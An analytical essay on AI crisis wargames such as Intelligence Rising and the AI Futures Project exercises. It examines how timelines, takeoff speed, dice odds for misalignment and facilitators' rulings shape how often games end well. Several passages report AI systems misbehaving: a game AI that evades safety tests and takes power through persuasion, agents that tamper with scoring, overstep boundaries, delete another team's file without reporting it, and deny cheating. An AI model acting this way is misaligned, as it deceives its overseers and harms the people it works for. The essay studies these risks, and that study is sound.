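The timeline limits how long players have to prepare, and the takeoff speed limits how much of that time comes after the danger is obvious. Suppose superintelligence is 36 months away in two games, and players in both get twelve decisions, one every three months. Governments refuse to negotiate seriously until AI matches human researchers. This happens after six months in the slow-takeoff game, which leaves ten rounds, and after 33 months in the fast-takeoff game, which leaves one. If a treaty takes five rounds to complete, players have time for it only in the slow-takeoff game.

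The AI Futures Project's own range for takeoff is about ten weeks to five years. In a game with three-month rounds, takeoff could therefore last anywhere from less than one round to twenty. A group that plays only the central case, about a year, gets four rounds.

Technical safety work needs warning time too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that a company may have good safety research but lack the time to adapt it to a system it was not meant for. They conclude that companies and governments cannot leave coordination on such research until the last moment. A fast takeoff gives players almost no time to adapt research or coordinate once it begins.

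The timeline also limits how the public can react. In Intelligence Rising, AI becomes the deciding issue in a US presidential election in only a few games, and only at the end. The facilitators attribute this to the speed of progress. But elections happen once every two turns, so voters in a four-turn game get about two chances to react. With a slower takeoff, the same simulated public could seem much more attentive to AI.

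### Why Intelligence Rising ran fast

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. They wanted the game to lead participants to conclude that progress might be quicker than they had expected, and they wanted the geopolitics to stay familiar. They told players that the pace was only an assumption, but by 2024 they had concluded "to our chagrin" that it was more accurate than their own estimates.

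This match between the game and real events is evidence only about the early turns, because the years from 2020 to 2024 amount to two turns of a game that usually lasts at least four. The technology tree has four levels, with AGI or an equally transformative set of AI services at the top, and most of the dramatic results come from the late turns. The match also rests on the designers' own overall judgment, made in hindsight.

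Dated, numerical predictions allow a stricter test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what had happened and found that progress on quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% after more data came in by July. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. On these quantitative measures, *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress, whereas the designers of Intelligence Rising had underestimated it.

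A game can get the pace of AI development right but misjudge who leads it. Intelligence Rising gave the leading roles to large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treated start-ups as outside shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups had been leading the development of the most innovative AI. They had modeled a general surge in popular AI products but did not anticipate anything as specific as ChatGPT's release.

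The match may also be partly luck. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had been too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. When nearly everyone errs in the same direction, designers who speed up their game for teaching purposes will land closer to the truth even if they have no special knowledge. Their success is a reason to distrust slow timelines in general, but it is only weak evidence that the later turns of this game will prove accurate.

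Even if a game matched the real pace of AI development perfectly, that would not test the facilitators' political judgment. They could still be wrong about how Chinese and American leaders bargain.

### What AI learns to do first

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, took part in a game in 2024. He came away thinking that assumptions about AI progress had a big effect on play, especially assumptions about when abilities such as superhuman persuasion appeared. This is one player's impression, but it is plausible.

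Two twelve-round games can have the same timeline, takeoff and players but differ in when AI becomes superhumanly persuasive. If this happens in round two, presidents, legislators and treaty negotiators spend the next ten rounds dealing with a system that can talk them into things, and the facilitator has to decide whether the person playing the President is still free to refuse. If it happens in round eleven, ordinary politics continues almost until the end, and the people who sign a treaty in round nine have made up their own minds.

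The order in which AI gains abilities also affects hacking. Intelligence Rising's technology tree includes automated discovery of software flaws and autonomous cyberweapons, which teams can develop before they reach the top level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams mostly use cyber power for spying early in a game. By the endgame it is often decisive, and occasionally a team wins with it before anyone has built the most advanced AI. Late in the game, one bloc often leads in cyber power while the other leads in AI research, and the first then steals the second's research. If the designers had made offensive hacking one of the last abilities AI gains, the leader's secrets would have been safer for longer.

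A date for superintelligence therefore doesn't specify when each important ability arrives. Designers could roll dice for those times, much as the AI Futures Project does for the AI's values, and record the results. Readers could then check whether games in which the AI became persuasive early ended differently from games in which it became persuasive late.

### Dates that keep moving

Forecasters have repeatedly changed their minds about both timeline and takeoff, and the AI Futures Project has done so more openly than most. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward the median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The project then published *AI 2040*, a policy scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had not delayed it by ten years.

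In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also added new methods, because it was unclear how long a coding task an AI would have to manage before it could replace engineers. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without it.

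| Date of the estimate | Milestone | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, in *AI 2027* | March 2027 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| By August 2026 | Superintelligence without government action, in *AI 2040* | 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
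| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 (all the forecasters) |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The rows track different milestones, so they do not form a single trend. But the April 2026 revision alone moved the date for the automated coder by about a year and a half. With three-month rounds, that is six rounds, more than the whole treaty takes in the invented example.

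The main evidence behind the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of that size by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

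The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

Where the speedup falls in this range greatly affects how many rounds players get. Suppose superintelligence is 24 months away at the old pace, and the new pace stays constant. At 1.1 times the old pace, it is about 22 months away, and players get seven full three-month rounds. They get five rounds at 1.4 times the old pace, four at double, and only two at 2.9 times. The five-round treaty just fits at 1.4 times but not at double. If AI keeps speeding up research, as Lifland and colleagues expect, players have even less time.

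In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

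These statements need not conflict. AI could do much useful research while each new advance becomes harder to find, keeping the overall pace about the same. Anthropic may also have been ahead in automating its research. METR's estimate deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, but it covers only one company, and a game usually applies a single pace to everyone.

Independent forecasters still disagree widely about timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's report, including a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within six to 12 months, or two to four rounds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many skeptics. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion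 would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040, which is at least 13 years from the end of 2026, or six full two-year turns of Intelligence Rising.

Several of the shorter forecasts rely on the same METR report, so they are not independent evidence for a short timeline. The report also mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so it is a poor guide to when AI will be able to out-argue a president. Better measurements may not settle the timeline soon, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

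Intelligence Rising's pace matched real progress up to 2024, but that match did not test how well the game predicts a takeoff. A takeoff depends on AI speeding up its own development, and AI was not yet doing much of that. METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in Anthropic's acceleration as recently as late 2025.

### Reading games built on older dates

A game can still be useful if its dates turn out to be wrong, because the interval between the start of play and superintelligence matters most. An exercise that runs from April to December 2027 covers the last nine months before superintelligence, and much of what players learn could apply equally well if those months fell in 2029 or 2030.

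Some of the setting does go out of date. The AI Futures Project's exercise assumes no major government intervention before April 2027. If the same crisis were set in 2030, the opening briefing would have to assume that governments had not used the three extra years to pass laws, negotiate or build up inspections. The leading companies and the people in office might also have changed.

METR's report gave readers more reason to prepare for a nine-month crisis, but it didn't make a 2025 game about such a crisis any more reliable as a guide to how governments would behave.

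The length of the game also affects how much readers can learn from its results. When players in a three-round game fail to reach a treaty, readers learn little about whether governments would want one. A failure in a twelve-round game is more informative because the players had more time to agree. A treaty in a three-round game would be remarkable if the facilitator had applied realistic delays, but often the facilitator will just have let diplomacy move unusually fast. A report on a game should therefore state how long the facilitator assumed treaties, inspections and factories would take, as well as the assumed date of superintelligence.

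The players' own expectations also go out of date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that in the first couple of turns, especially in games before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, players worried mainly about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. They usually turned to catastrophic risks later. Players who had spent 2026 reading about accelerating AI research might start on a treaty at once. If players wait two rounds to start on a treaty that takes five, they have ample time to finish it in a twelve-round game but cannot finish it in a six-round one.

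## How much of the ending is set by the odds of misalignment and the technical rulings?

Players in an AI crisis game can have years to prepare, negotiate a treaty and keep to it, and still lose. Somebody eventually builds a very powerful AI, and the ending depends heavily on whether it is safe. Players can't settle that by negotiating, and the designers don't know the answer either, so they leave it to dice or to the facilitator. Whoever chooses the odds therefore has a large influence on how often the game ends well.

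### Drawing the AI's values

The AI Futures Project's exercises use chance at the start. Adler says he rolled dice for his character's values because he and the project's team believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The first powerful AIs might happen to share human values, or they might pursue others. In the "Optimal China" game, the person playing the AI drew its goals from a distribution that included aligned, misaligned and mixed goals.

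A partly misaligned AI can be hard for the other players to recognize. The AI in "Optimal China" sought power but kept to some ethical limits. The US companies missed the problem because their safety tests mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided. The humans' prospects therefore also depended on a technical premise about what safety tests can detect.

The draw comes before the first round, so players cannot improve the AI's starting values. They can only try to discover those values and respond. This is reasonable for a game that opens with the AI already built, but players get no benefit from anything a more careful company might have done during training.

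### A separate roll for every team

In Intelligence Rising, the decisive roll comes at the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that more than one team often completes the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each team rolls separately for its system's safety, and if any system is unsafe, the closing story goes badly. Safety research appears to improve a team's chances, but companies tend to neglect it until close to deployment and then rush to fill the gaps.

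Neither group seems to have published its odds. Adler gives none for his dice, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how likely a system is to pass. The facilitator of one online game reported rolling a ten-sided die for an AI that China had spent years checking, but didn't say which numbers would have meant disaster. When a reader asked for the full rules, a developer replied that many were still unfinished and known only to the developers.

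Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 70% chance of being safe. If one team deploys, the chance of a safe ending is 70%. With two teams it is 0.70 × 0.70, or 49%, and with three it is 34%. The chance roughly halves between one team and three, even if all the teams are equally careful. Races in such a game therefore end badly partly because the rules require every roll to succeed.

Players can make a race more dangerous too. If three hurried teams skip safety work and each system's chance of being safe falls to 50%, the chance that all three are safe drops from 34% to 12.5%. The players caused that further drop, though the designers decided how much skipping safety work would lower the odds.

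Axios wrote that the Intelligence Rising project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will drive the reckless adoption of unsafe technologies. The games provide some evidence that people playing company executives will rush, but they can't validate the claim that rushing leads to catastrophe, because the odds used for the dice rolls already include an assumption about that.

Separate rolls also imply that one team's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Real companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods, so their systems could easily share a flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a common flaw makes every system unsafe, and that otherwise each has an 87.5% chance of being safe. A single system is still safe 70% of the time, but adding teams reduces the chance that all the systems are safe by much less than it would with separate rolls.

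| Teams that deploy | All safe, separate risks | All safe, partly shared risks | All safe, entirely shared risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two | 49% | 61% | 70% |
| Three | 34% | 54% | 70% |

The rule that one unsafe AI spoils the ending matters even more. The rule is plausible if a single hostile system could overpower everyone else, but safe systems might be able to contain an unsafe one. If two safe AIs could reliably contain a third, a race between three teams with independent risks would end well 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a single developer. Players would then learn from the same dice that competition makes the world safer. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario about competing AIs, the rivals divide up the future and humanity keeps Earth, even though one of the most powerful systems is misaligned. Researchers don't know which assumption is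 closer to the truth, but a facilitator has to choose one before rolling the dice.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe an agreement, which no party manages to violate, to slow development until people can verify safety with very high confidence. Even then, the facilitator typically rolls a die to decide how the story ends. They say the roll represents two challenges, governing AI effectively around the world and finding robust technical solutions. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, both would succeed 64% of the time, and players couldn't tell from a bad roll which had failed.

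A single die also represents small risks poorly. On a ten-sided die, the smallest risk above zero is 10%. If a treaty has reduced the danger to 1%, the facilitator must round it down to zero or up to 10%. Rolling two ten-sided dice to get a number from 1 to 100 would solve this, but someone would have to justify the more precise estimate.

The facilitators write that humanity's survival came down to dice in virtually all of their races, "something that we should all find unacceptable". Many people would feel the same about a real gamble of this kind. But the designers used dice to settle a question they couldn't answer, so the games' endings are no evidence that humanity's survival would depend on chance in the real world.

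### How much the opening draw matters

A similar calculation works for the AI Futures Project's opening draw. Suppose, for simplicity, that an AI is either aligned or misaligned. Suppose also, as an illustration, that 90% of games with an aligned AI end well, compared with 20% of games with a misaligned one. If the designers give the AI a one-in-five chance of being aligned, 34% of all games end well (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2). If they give it a four-in-five chance, 76% do. The share of games that end well more than doubles, even if players make exactly the same decisions in response to each kind of AI.

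At even odds of misalignment, 55% of games end well, and the alignment draw accounts for about half of the variation between endings. If a good ending scores 1 and a bad one 0, the variance, a standard measure of spread, is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. The difference between the aligned games (average score 0.9) and the misaligned games (0.2) contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2)², or about 0.12. Everything else, including the players' decisions, the facilitator's rulings and later dice, accounts for the other half.

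Chance can also make two series of games look very different. If each game's AI has an even chance of being aligned, a series of ten games could easily have anywhere from three to seven aligned AIs. Organizers should expect about 41% of games to end well with three, and about 69% with seven. Someone comparing the two series might credit the better result to wiser players or a better policy, when that group had only drawn more aligned AIs.

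However, the variance doesn't measure the effect of a premise that is the same in every game. If the designers made every AI misaligned, that premise would hold good endings to 20% of games, but the draw would explain none of the variation between games. A fixed premise can therefore have the greatest effect on the results and still be the hardest to notice in them.

These figures assume that endings differ greatly depending on whether the AI is aligned, and the players help to determine how much they differ. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI 92 behind the curve*, credits his game's good ending to a lucky opening roll. He was also struck by how strongly players felt drawn to trust the AIs and accept that everyone was doomed if the AIs were misaligned. They feared that others would delegate to AI anyway and that anyone who held back would lose. Once players have handed over control, the ending depends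 largely on whether the AIs happen to be aligned.

If players instead kept the AI under tight restrictions, they would gain less from an aligned one and lose less to a misaligned one. Suppose 70% of games ended well with an aligned AI and 50% with a misaligned one. Raising the odds of an aligned AI from one in five to four in five would then increase good endings only from 54% to 66%. At even odds, whether the AI was aligned would explain about 4% of the variation in endings, rather than half. The gap between the two success rates is therefore useful to measure, and it gives some indication of how willing people are to delegate.

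The odds also affect which policy lesson players draw. With the original figures and one aligned draw in five, only 3% of bad endings involve an aligned AI, so players will reasonably conclude that nearly everything depends on preventing or containing misalignment. With four aligned draws in five, a third of bad endings involve an aligned AI, and avoiding war or a seizure of power when the AI is aligned becomes much more important. Mowshowitz likewise wrote that the priority players should give to not "turning wins into losses" depends on how many worlds they assume would go well by default.

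An aligned AI can still produce a bad ending. According to its podcast description, Win-Win's *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* explains why so many of Kokotajlo's games end with one person taking over the world. An AI that does what its controller wants would make such a takeover easier. "Aligned" therefore needs a definition before anyone sets the odds, because some definitions would cover both an AI that obeys its company's chief executive and an AI that cares about everyone.

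### Rulings on the spot

Designers can't prepare a dice roll for everything players might try, so facilitators have to make many rulings themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how much Intelligence Rising's facilitators differed in judging the safety of an advanced AI. Suppose that, after the same safety research, one facilitator gives a system an 80% chance of being safe and another gives it 50%. If three teams each deploy such a system, the chance that all three are safe is 51% under the first facilitator and 12.5% under the second. The second facilitator's players would leave with a much more pessimistic view of AI races, even if they had played the same way.

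The three facilitators took part in 20, 19 and 15 games, running some of them together, so the published patterns don't depend on one person's rulings. But the paper doesn't break down the endings by facilitator. After 17 of the 43 games, a facilitator filled in a form covering the main events and any changes to the format. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't mention any record of the odds that teams faced. Without one, nobody can work out how much the differences mattered.

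Time pressure makes rulings less reliable. Someone who had played both an AI Futures game lasting over six hours and a similar 90-minute exercise wished for accurate responses to players' creative strategies, but both games seemed limited by how quickly the person in charge could make ad hoc calls. In an Intelligence Rising game, Alphabet pursued AGI behind the US government's back. The facilitator admitted afterwards that dice should have determined whether the company could keep this secret, but said the move had come as a surprise.

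Such a ruling can matter as much as the safety roll, because a government that discovers the project can intervene before there is an AI to roll for. A facilitator who has spent years reading about AI may well judge the chance of discovery better than a die with arbitrary odds. But players hear only the outcome ("nobody notices"), and can't tell whether the facilitator thought discovery was unlikely, thought it was impossible, or hadn't considered it.

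Fixed rules are easier to inspect. Anyone can read a rule such as "if any system is unsafe, the ending is bad" before play, question it, and calculate its consequences. Fixed rules also reduce differences between games. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, where much of *Intelligence Rising* was developed, the game's designers replaced an expert's free narration with set procedures for resolving actions and generating random events. This made games more consistent and let people with less expertise run them. However, fixed rules provide no good way to resolve a strategy that their writers didn't anticipate.

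Dice fall somewhere in between, because the roll is public and obviously random, which can make it feel neutral, but the number a player needs to roll depends on an assumption the facilitator may have made moments earlier. In the same online game, the US players offered to submit to Chinese rule to try to prevent catastrophe. The facilitator gave them a very low chance of success, and the roll failed. The failure mostly reflected the facilitator's opinion of what a populist president could get away with.

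Some wargames use a "white cell", a person or group assigned specifically to adjudicate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that this can help when players might otherwise doubt the facilitator's objectivity. A white cell would be especially useful for technical rulings, since two or three specialists could each write down their odds before discussing them. The spread of their answers would show how much the ending depended on which specialists the organizers chose.

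Replacing the facilitator with an AI model doesn't remove assumptions from the rulings. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* describes a developer's simulated AI race in which language models act as judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce resource limits, while newer models managed it. Arithmetic errors are easy to catch, but a bias toward failed treaties that a judge had picked up from its training data would be much harder to notice.

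### Can experts supply the odds?

The number on a safety die should represent the chance that a particular advanced AI, built by a particular team after a certain amount of safety work, will be dangerous if deployed. The odds in the AI Futures Project's draw should represent the chance that the AI has harmful goals when play begins. But experts' public estimates are usually of "p(doom)", the overall probability that AI leads to human extinction or a similar catastrophe.

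Those estimates cover almost the whole range. *The Problem*, by the research leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI is a nonprofit that calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The AI safety researcher known as Davidad has gone from about 70% to under 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. Davidad thinks that training models on written principles makes them good, that heavy training on automatically checked tasks makes them bad, and that the market will push developers toward the first approach.

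Neither figure should be used directly as the odds for a die roll. MIRI's estimate assumes that governments don't respond, but players may provide that response. Mowshowitz's objection to Davidad's reasoning, in the same episode, shows another problem. If misaligned AI is fatal, a 95% chance that AI is aligned means that the chance of doom is at least 5%, and it could be much higher because people could still cause a catastrophe with an aligned AI.

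Using p(doom) as the odds of misalignment can also count the same precautions twice. An expert might think an advanced AI is 80% likely to be misaligned, but that people would catch and contain it half the time. Leaving other dangers aside, that expert's p(doom) is 40%, which already accounts for containment. If a designer sets the die roll for misalignment at 40% and then lets players contain the AI half the time, only 20% of runs end in catastrophe.

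Experts also disagree about what counts as doom. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Davidad accepts that biological humans will gradually lose power to AI, calling this "one hundred percent inevitable" but not necessarily bad. Someone who expects the same events but considers them a catastrophe could report a p(doom) close to 100%. A game designer couldn't use the average of their two estimates to decide how often to make the AI misaligned.

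Designers could get more useful answers by asking narrower questions. They could describe the AI and the team's safety work to several experts, and ask each for the chance that the system would seize power if its developers deployed it without further precautions. The answers would still be guesses about a kind of system nobody has built, but they would match the event that the die represents, and designers could publish the range.

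### Can tests of today's models supply them?

Researchers can measure misbehavior in existing AI directly. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one example, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

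Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates shouldn't be used as the die's odds of misalignment, because they measure how often one model misbehaves across many tasks, while the die represents whether a whole system is dangerous. A model that cheats in 4% of runs might have harmless goals and occasionally cut corners, or it might have harmful goals and behave well whenever it suspects a test.

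Converting the rate into the chance of at least one incident doesn't solve the problem. If each run carried an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs, and would almost certainly do so in 1,000. But most of those incidents would be closer to the deleted file than to an attempt to take over the world.

The results also depend on the test. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Even models from the same company differ greatly. Gray Swan recorded cheating in 8.0% of runs for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A game that gives Google one fixed chance of building a safe AI can't represent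 that difference.

Everyday cheating can still reasonably be seen as a warning sign. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that such behavior suggests worse trouble where more is at stake. This has some experimental support: Anthropic researchers found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training later developed more serious forms of misaligned behavior, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This is a good reason to raise the odds of misalignment for a company that rewards cheating, but the size of the increase would be a guess, because the evidence doesn't show how to convert a cheating rate into the chance that a much more capable AI would try to seize power.

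A good test result is hard to convert into new odds of misalignment for the same reason. Suppose a designer starts at even odds and thinks that 90% of aligned systems would pass a cheating test, compared with 60% of misaligned ones. Passing would lower the chance of misalignment from 50% to 40%. If misaligned systems could also pass 90% of the time, the chance would stay at 50%. The size of the change depends on how well a misaligned AI can hide, which nobody knows for systems more advanced than today's.

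METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. These cases show that such behavior happens outside fiction, and they could help a facilitator invent realistic events. But METR collected known incidents, not a random sample of agent activity, so dividing 44 by the total number of tasks would not reliably estimate how often agents behave this way.

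Measurements also can't settle what designers mean by misalignment. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, complains in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that the definition of "scheming" is unclear and changes with the context. He thinks AIs will always be scheming under some definitions, while others seem narrow and unnatural to him. Two designers could agree about everything an AI would do and still assign different odds of misalignment because they defined the term differently.

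### Why roll dice at all?

Using a secret die roll to decide whether the AI is misaligned is usually better than the alternatives, though the odds have so little basis that a die may seem falsely precise. If the AI Futures Project simply decided that its AI was misaligned, players who knew the designers' views could guess this and treat the AI as an enemy from the first round. With a secret roll, players must decide how far to trust a system whose values they can't see, which is closer to the problem a real government would face.

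Dice also prevent the facilitator from choosing an ending for dramatic effect or to make a point. Without dice, a facilitator who worries about AI might find a reason for every safety plan to fail, even without meaning to be unfair. Responding to Mowshowitz's remark about how strongly technical assumptions affected play, one reader of his account liked the idea of building dice rolls for various plausible options into the game. Players who disagree about those assumptions can then play together without first settling the argument.

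Rolling a die for misalignment stops the designers from choosing how a particular game ends, but they still choose roughly how often games end badly when they set the odds. Publishing the odds would let readers see that choice, and reporting results separately for aligned and misaligned draws would let them substitute their own odds. If, for illustration, 90% of aligned games and 20% of misaligned games ended well, a reader who thinks misalignment is 5% likely would expect 86.5% of all games to end well, while one who thinks it is 90% likely would expect 27%.

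This substitution works only if players would behave the same way under different odds. Players who know that four draws in five are aligned will probably trust the AI sooner than players who know that only one in five is. If they do, a misaligned AI will meet less resistance, and fewer of its games will end well. To measure this effect, organizers would need to run games at both settings and tell players the odds.

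## Have changed premises reversed the result?

Organizers seem to have rarely rerun an AI crisis game with one premise deliberately changed. The closest example is a comparison by someone who played in two of the AI Futures Project's games. In one, a US government worried about AI led a pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried power, and the AIs won easily.

### Washington's pause and Beijing's

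The US-led game followed a scenario similar to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's policy proposal. The game's premise was that the US executive branch was far more alarmed about AI and far more competent than the participant expects it to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The agreement held, and the participant credits it with the humans' victory.

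The "Optimal China" game gave the same qualities to Beijing, which regarded both an AI takeover and American dominance of AI as unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as players expected them to in real life. China failed to get a pause. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support its counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

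The AIs gained power largely through persuasion. Once they were very good at it, though not yet superhuman, everyone who mattered needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited every quarrel between humans. The AIs won even though non-nuclear missile strikes on data centers removed much of the world's computing power at one point.

The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks fail, it can probably win the race anyway, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China has no comparable alternative. Even if it led in safety and put everything into catching up on computing power, it would have nothing to offer an American government and company that didn't care about takeover.

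Some invented numbers show why American beliefs matter so much in this account. Let control of the whole future be worth 100 points, and suppose that the United States wins any race unless AI takes over. A treaty splits the future equally and leaves a 5% risk of takeover, so it is worth 47.5 points to the United States (0.95 × 50). The value of racing is:

100 × (1 − r)

Here r is the US government's estimate of the risk of takeover. The US government prefers racing to the treaty unless r is above 52.5%. China expects to lose the race and get nothing, so it prefers the treaty whatever the risk.

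If China improves its offer to give the United States 80% of the future, the treaty is worth 76 points and Washington accepts when it puts the risk, r, above 24%. An American government that puts the risk at 10% would still refuse. China's estimate of the risk doesn't enter the American calculation, so making the Chinese government more worried changes what it asks for but not what Washington will accept.

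Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, and wanted to see another attempt in which it pushed harder for an early deal. This might work if China could credibly threaten to halve America's chance of winning the race, for example through sabotage. On the same numbers, Washington would then prefer even an equal split once r was above 5%. But such a threat could also start a war, and China had little time to build pressure because the game began about nine months before superintelligence.

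### What two games can establish

The participant's explanation is convincing, but it rests on one game of each kind. The two games probably had different players, and the AI's goals are chosen again for each game. In the session Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, they were chosen by rolling dice.

If every game had a 55% chance of ending well, whichever government was worried, a win in the US-led game and a loss in "Optimal China" would happen about a quarter of the time (0.55 × 0.45). If the premise instead mattered so much that 90% of games ended well with a worried United States and only 20% with a worried China, the same results would happen 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should end up about 74% confident that the premise matters that much.

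A few more games would help a lot. If three US-led games ended well and three "Optimal China" games ended badly, randomly assigning the three good and three bad endings to the six games would produce that split only one time in 20.

The draw of the AI's goals probably mattered more in "Optimal China". In the US-led game, the humans stopped before they had to rely on much more powerful AI, which limited the harm that bad goals could do. In "Optimal China", nobody secured a pause, and the AI turned out to be a power-seeker whose misalignment the companies had missed. With a luckier draw, the same failed diplomacy might have left the United States dominant, which China would have hated, but with people still in charge. The change of premise can therefore explain why only one game produced a pause, but it is a less complete explanation of why the AIs won the other.

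The two games also differed in more than one premise. Compared with the US-led game, "Optimal China" had a more worried Chinese government and a less worried American one. Separating the two effects would require games with all four combinations of more and less worried governments, assuming that the Chinese team behaved as expected in the US-led game.

| | China behaves as expected | China is worried and competent |
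|---|---|---|
| US behaves as expected | Endings vary (the usual exercise) | AIs won easily (one game) |
| US is worried and competent | Humans won easily (one game) | No reported game |

One defeat shows that a worried China doesn't guarantee a pause. It doesn't show that China's concern is useless, because the usual exercise sometimes ends badly too. The untested case, in which both governments are worried, would be worth running to see whether they can agree on terms or still disagree about who gets what.

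### A pause by assumption

The US-led game assumed that the US government wants a pause, which may be the hardest part of achieving one. The AI Futures Project's published proposal, *AI 2040*, does the same. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the government does what the project recommends. The news site Semafor compared the proposal to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed.

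The proposal presents the choice as one for American presidential candidates in 2028:

- Plan D is to race at full speed.
- Plan C is to slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China.
- Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes.
- Plan A is a deal with China for a slower, verified development of AI.
- Plan S is a deal to shut development down.

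Under Plan A, new research and training take place only in data centers that foreign inspectors can enter, and the results are public. This lets each side check for cheating and helps companies in other countries catch up. If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the data centers built under it so that they don't resume the race with far more chips than before. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much computing power makes AI research three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it about ten times as fast.

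A game can test whether China accepts the plan's terms, whether allies cooperate and what happens when someone suspects cheating. It can't test how likely Washington is to propose the plan, because the designers have already decided that. Evidence for that has to come from politics. Kokotajlo was encouraged when, after the proposal came out, about 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the petition. If he is right about its importance, the US-led game has become more relevant, but the petition doesn't make the game's results more reliable.

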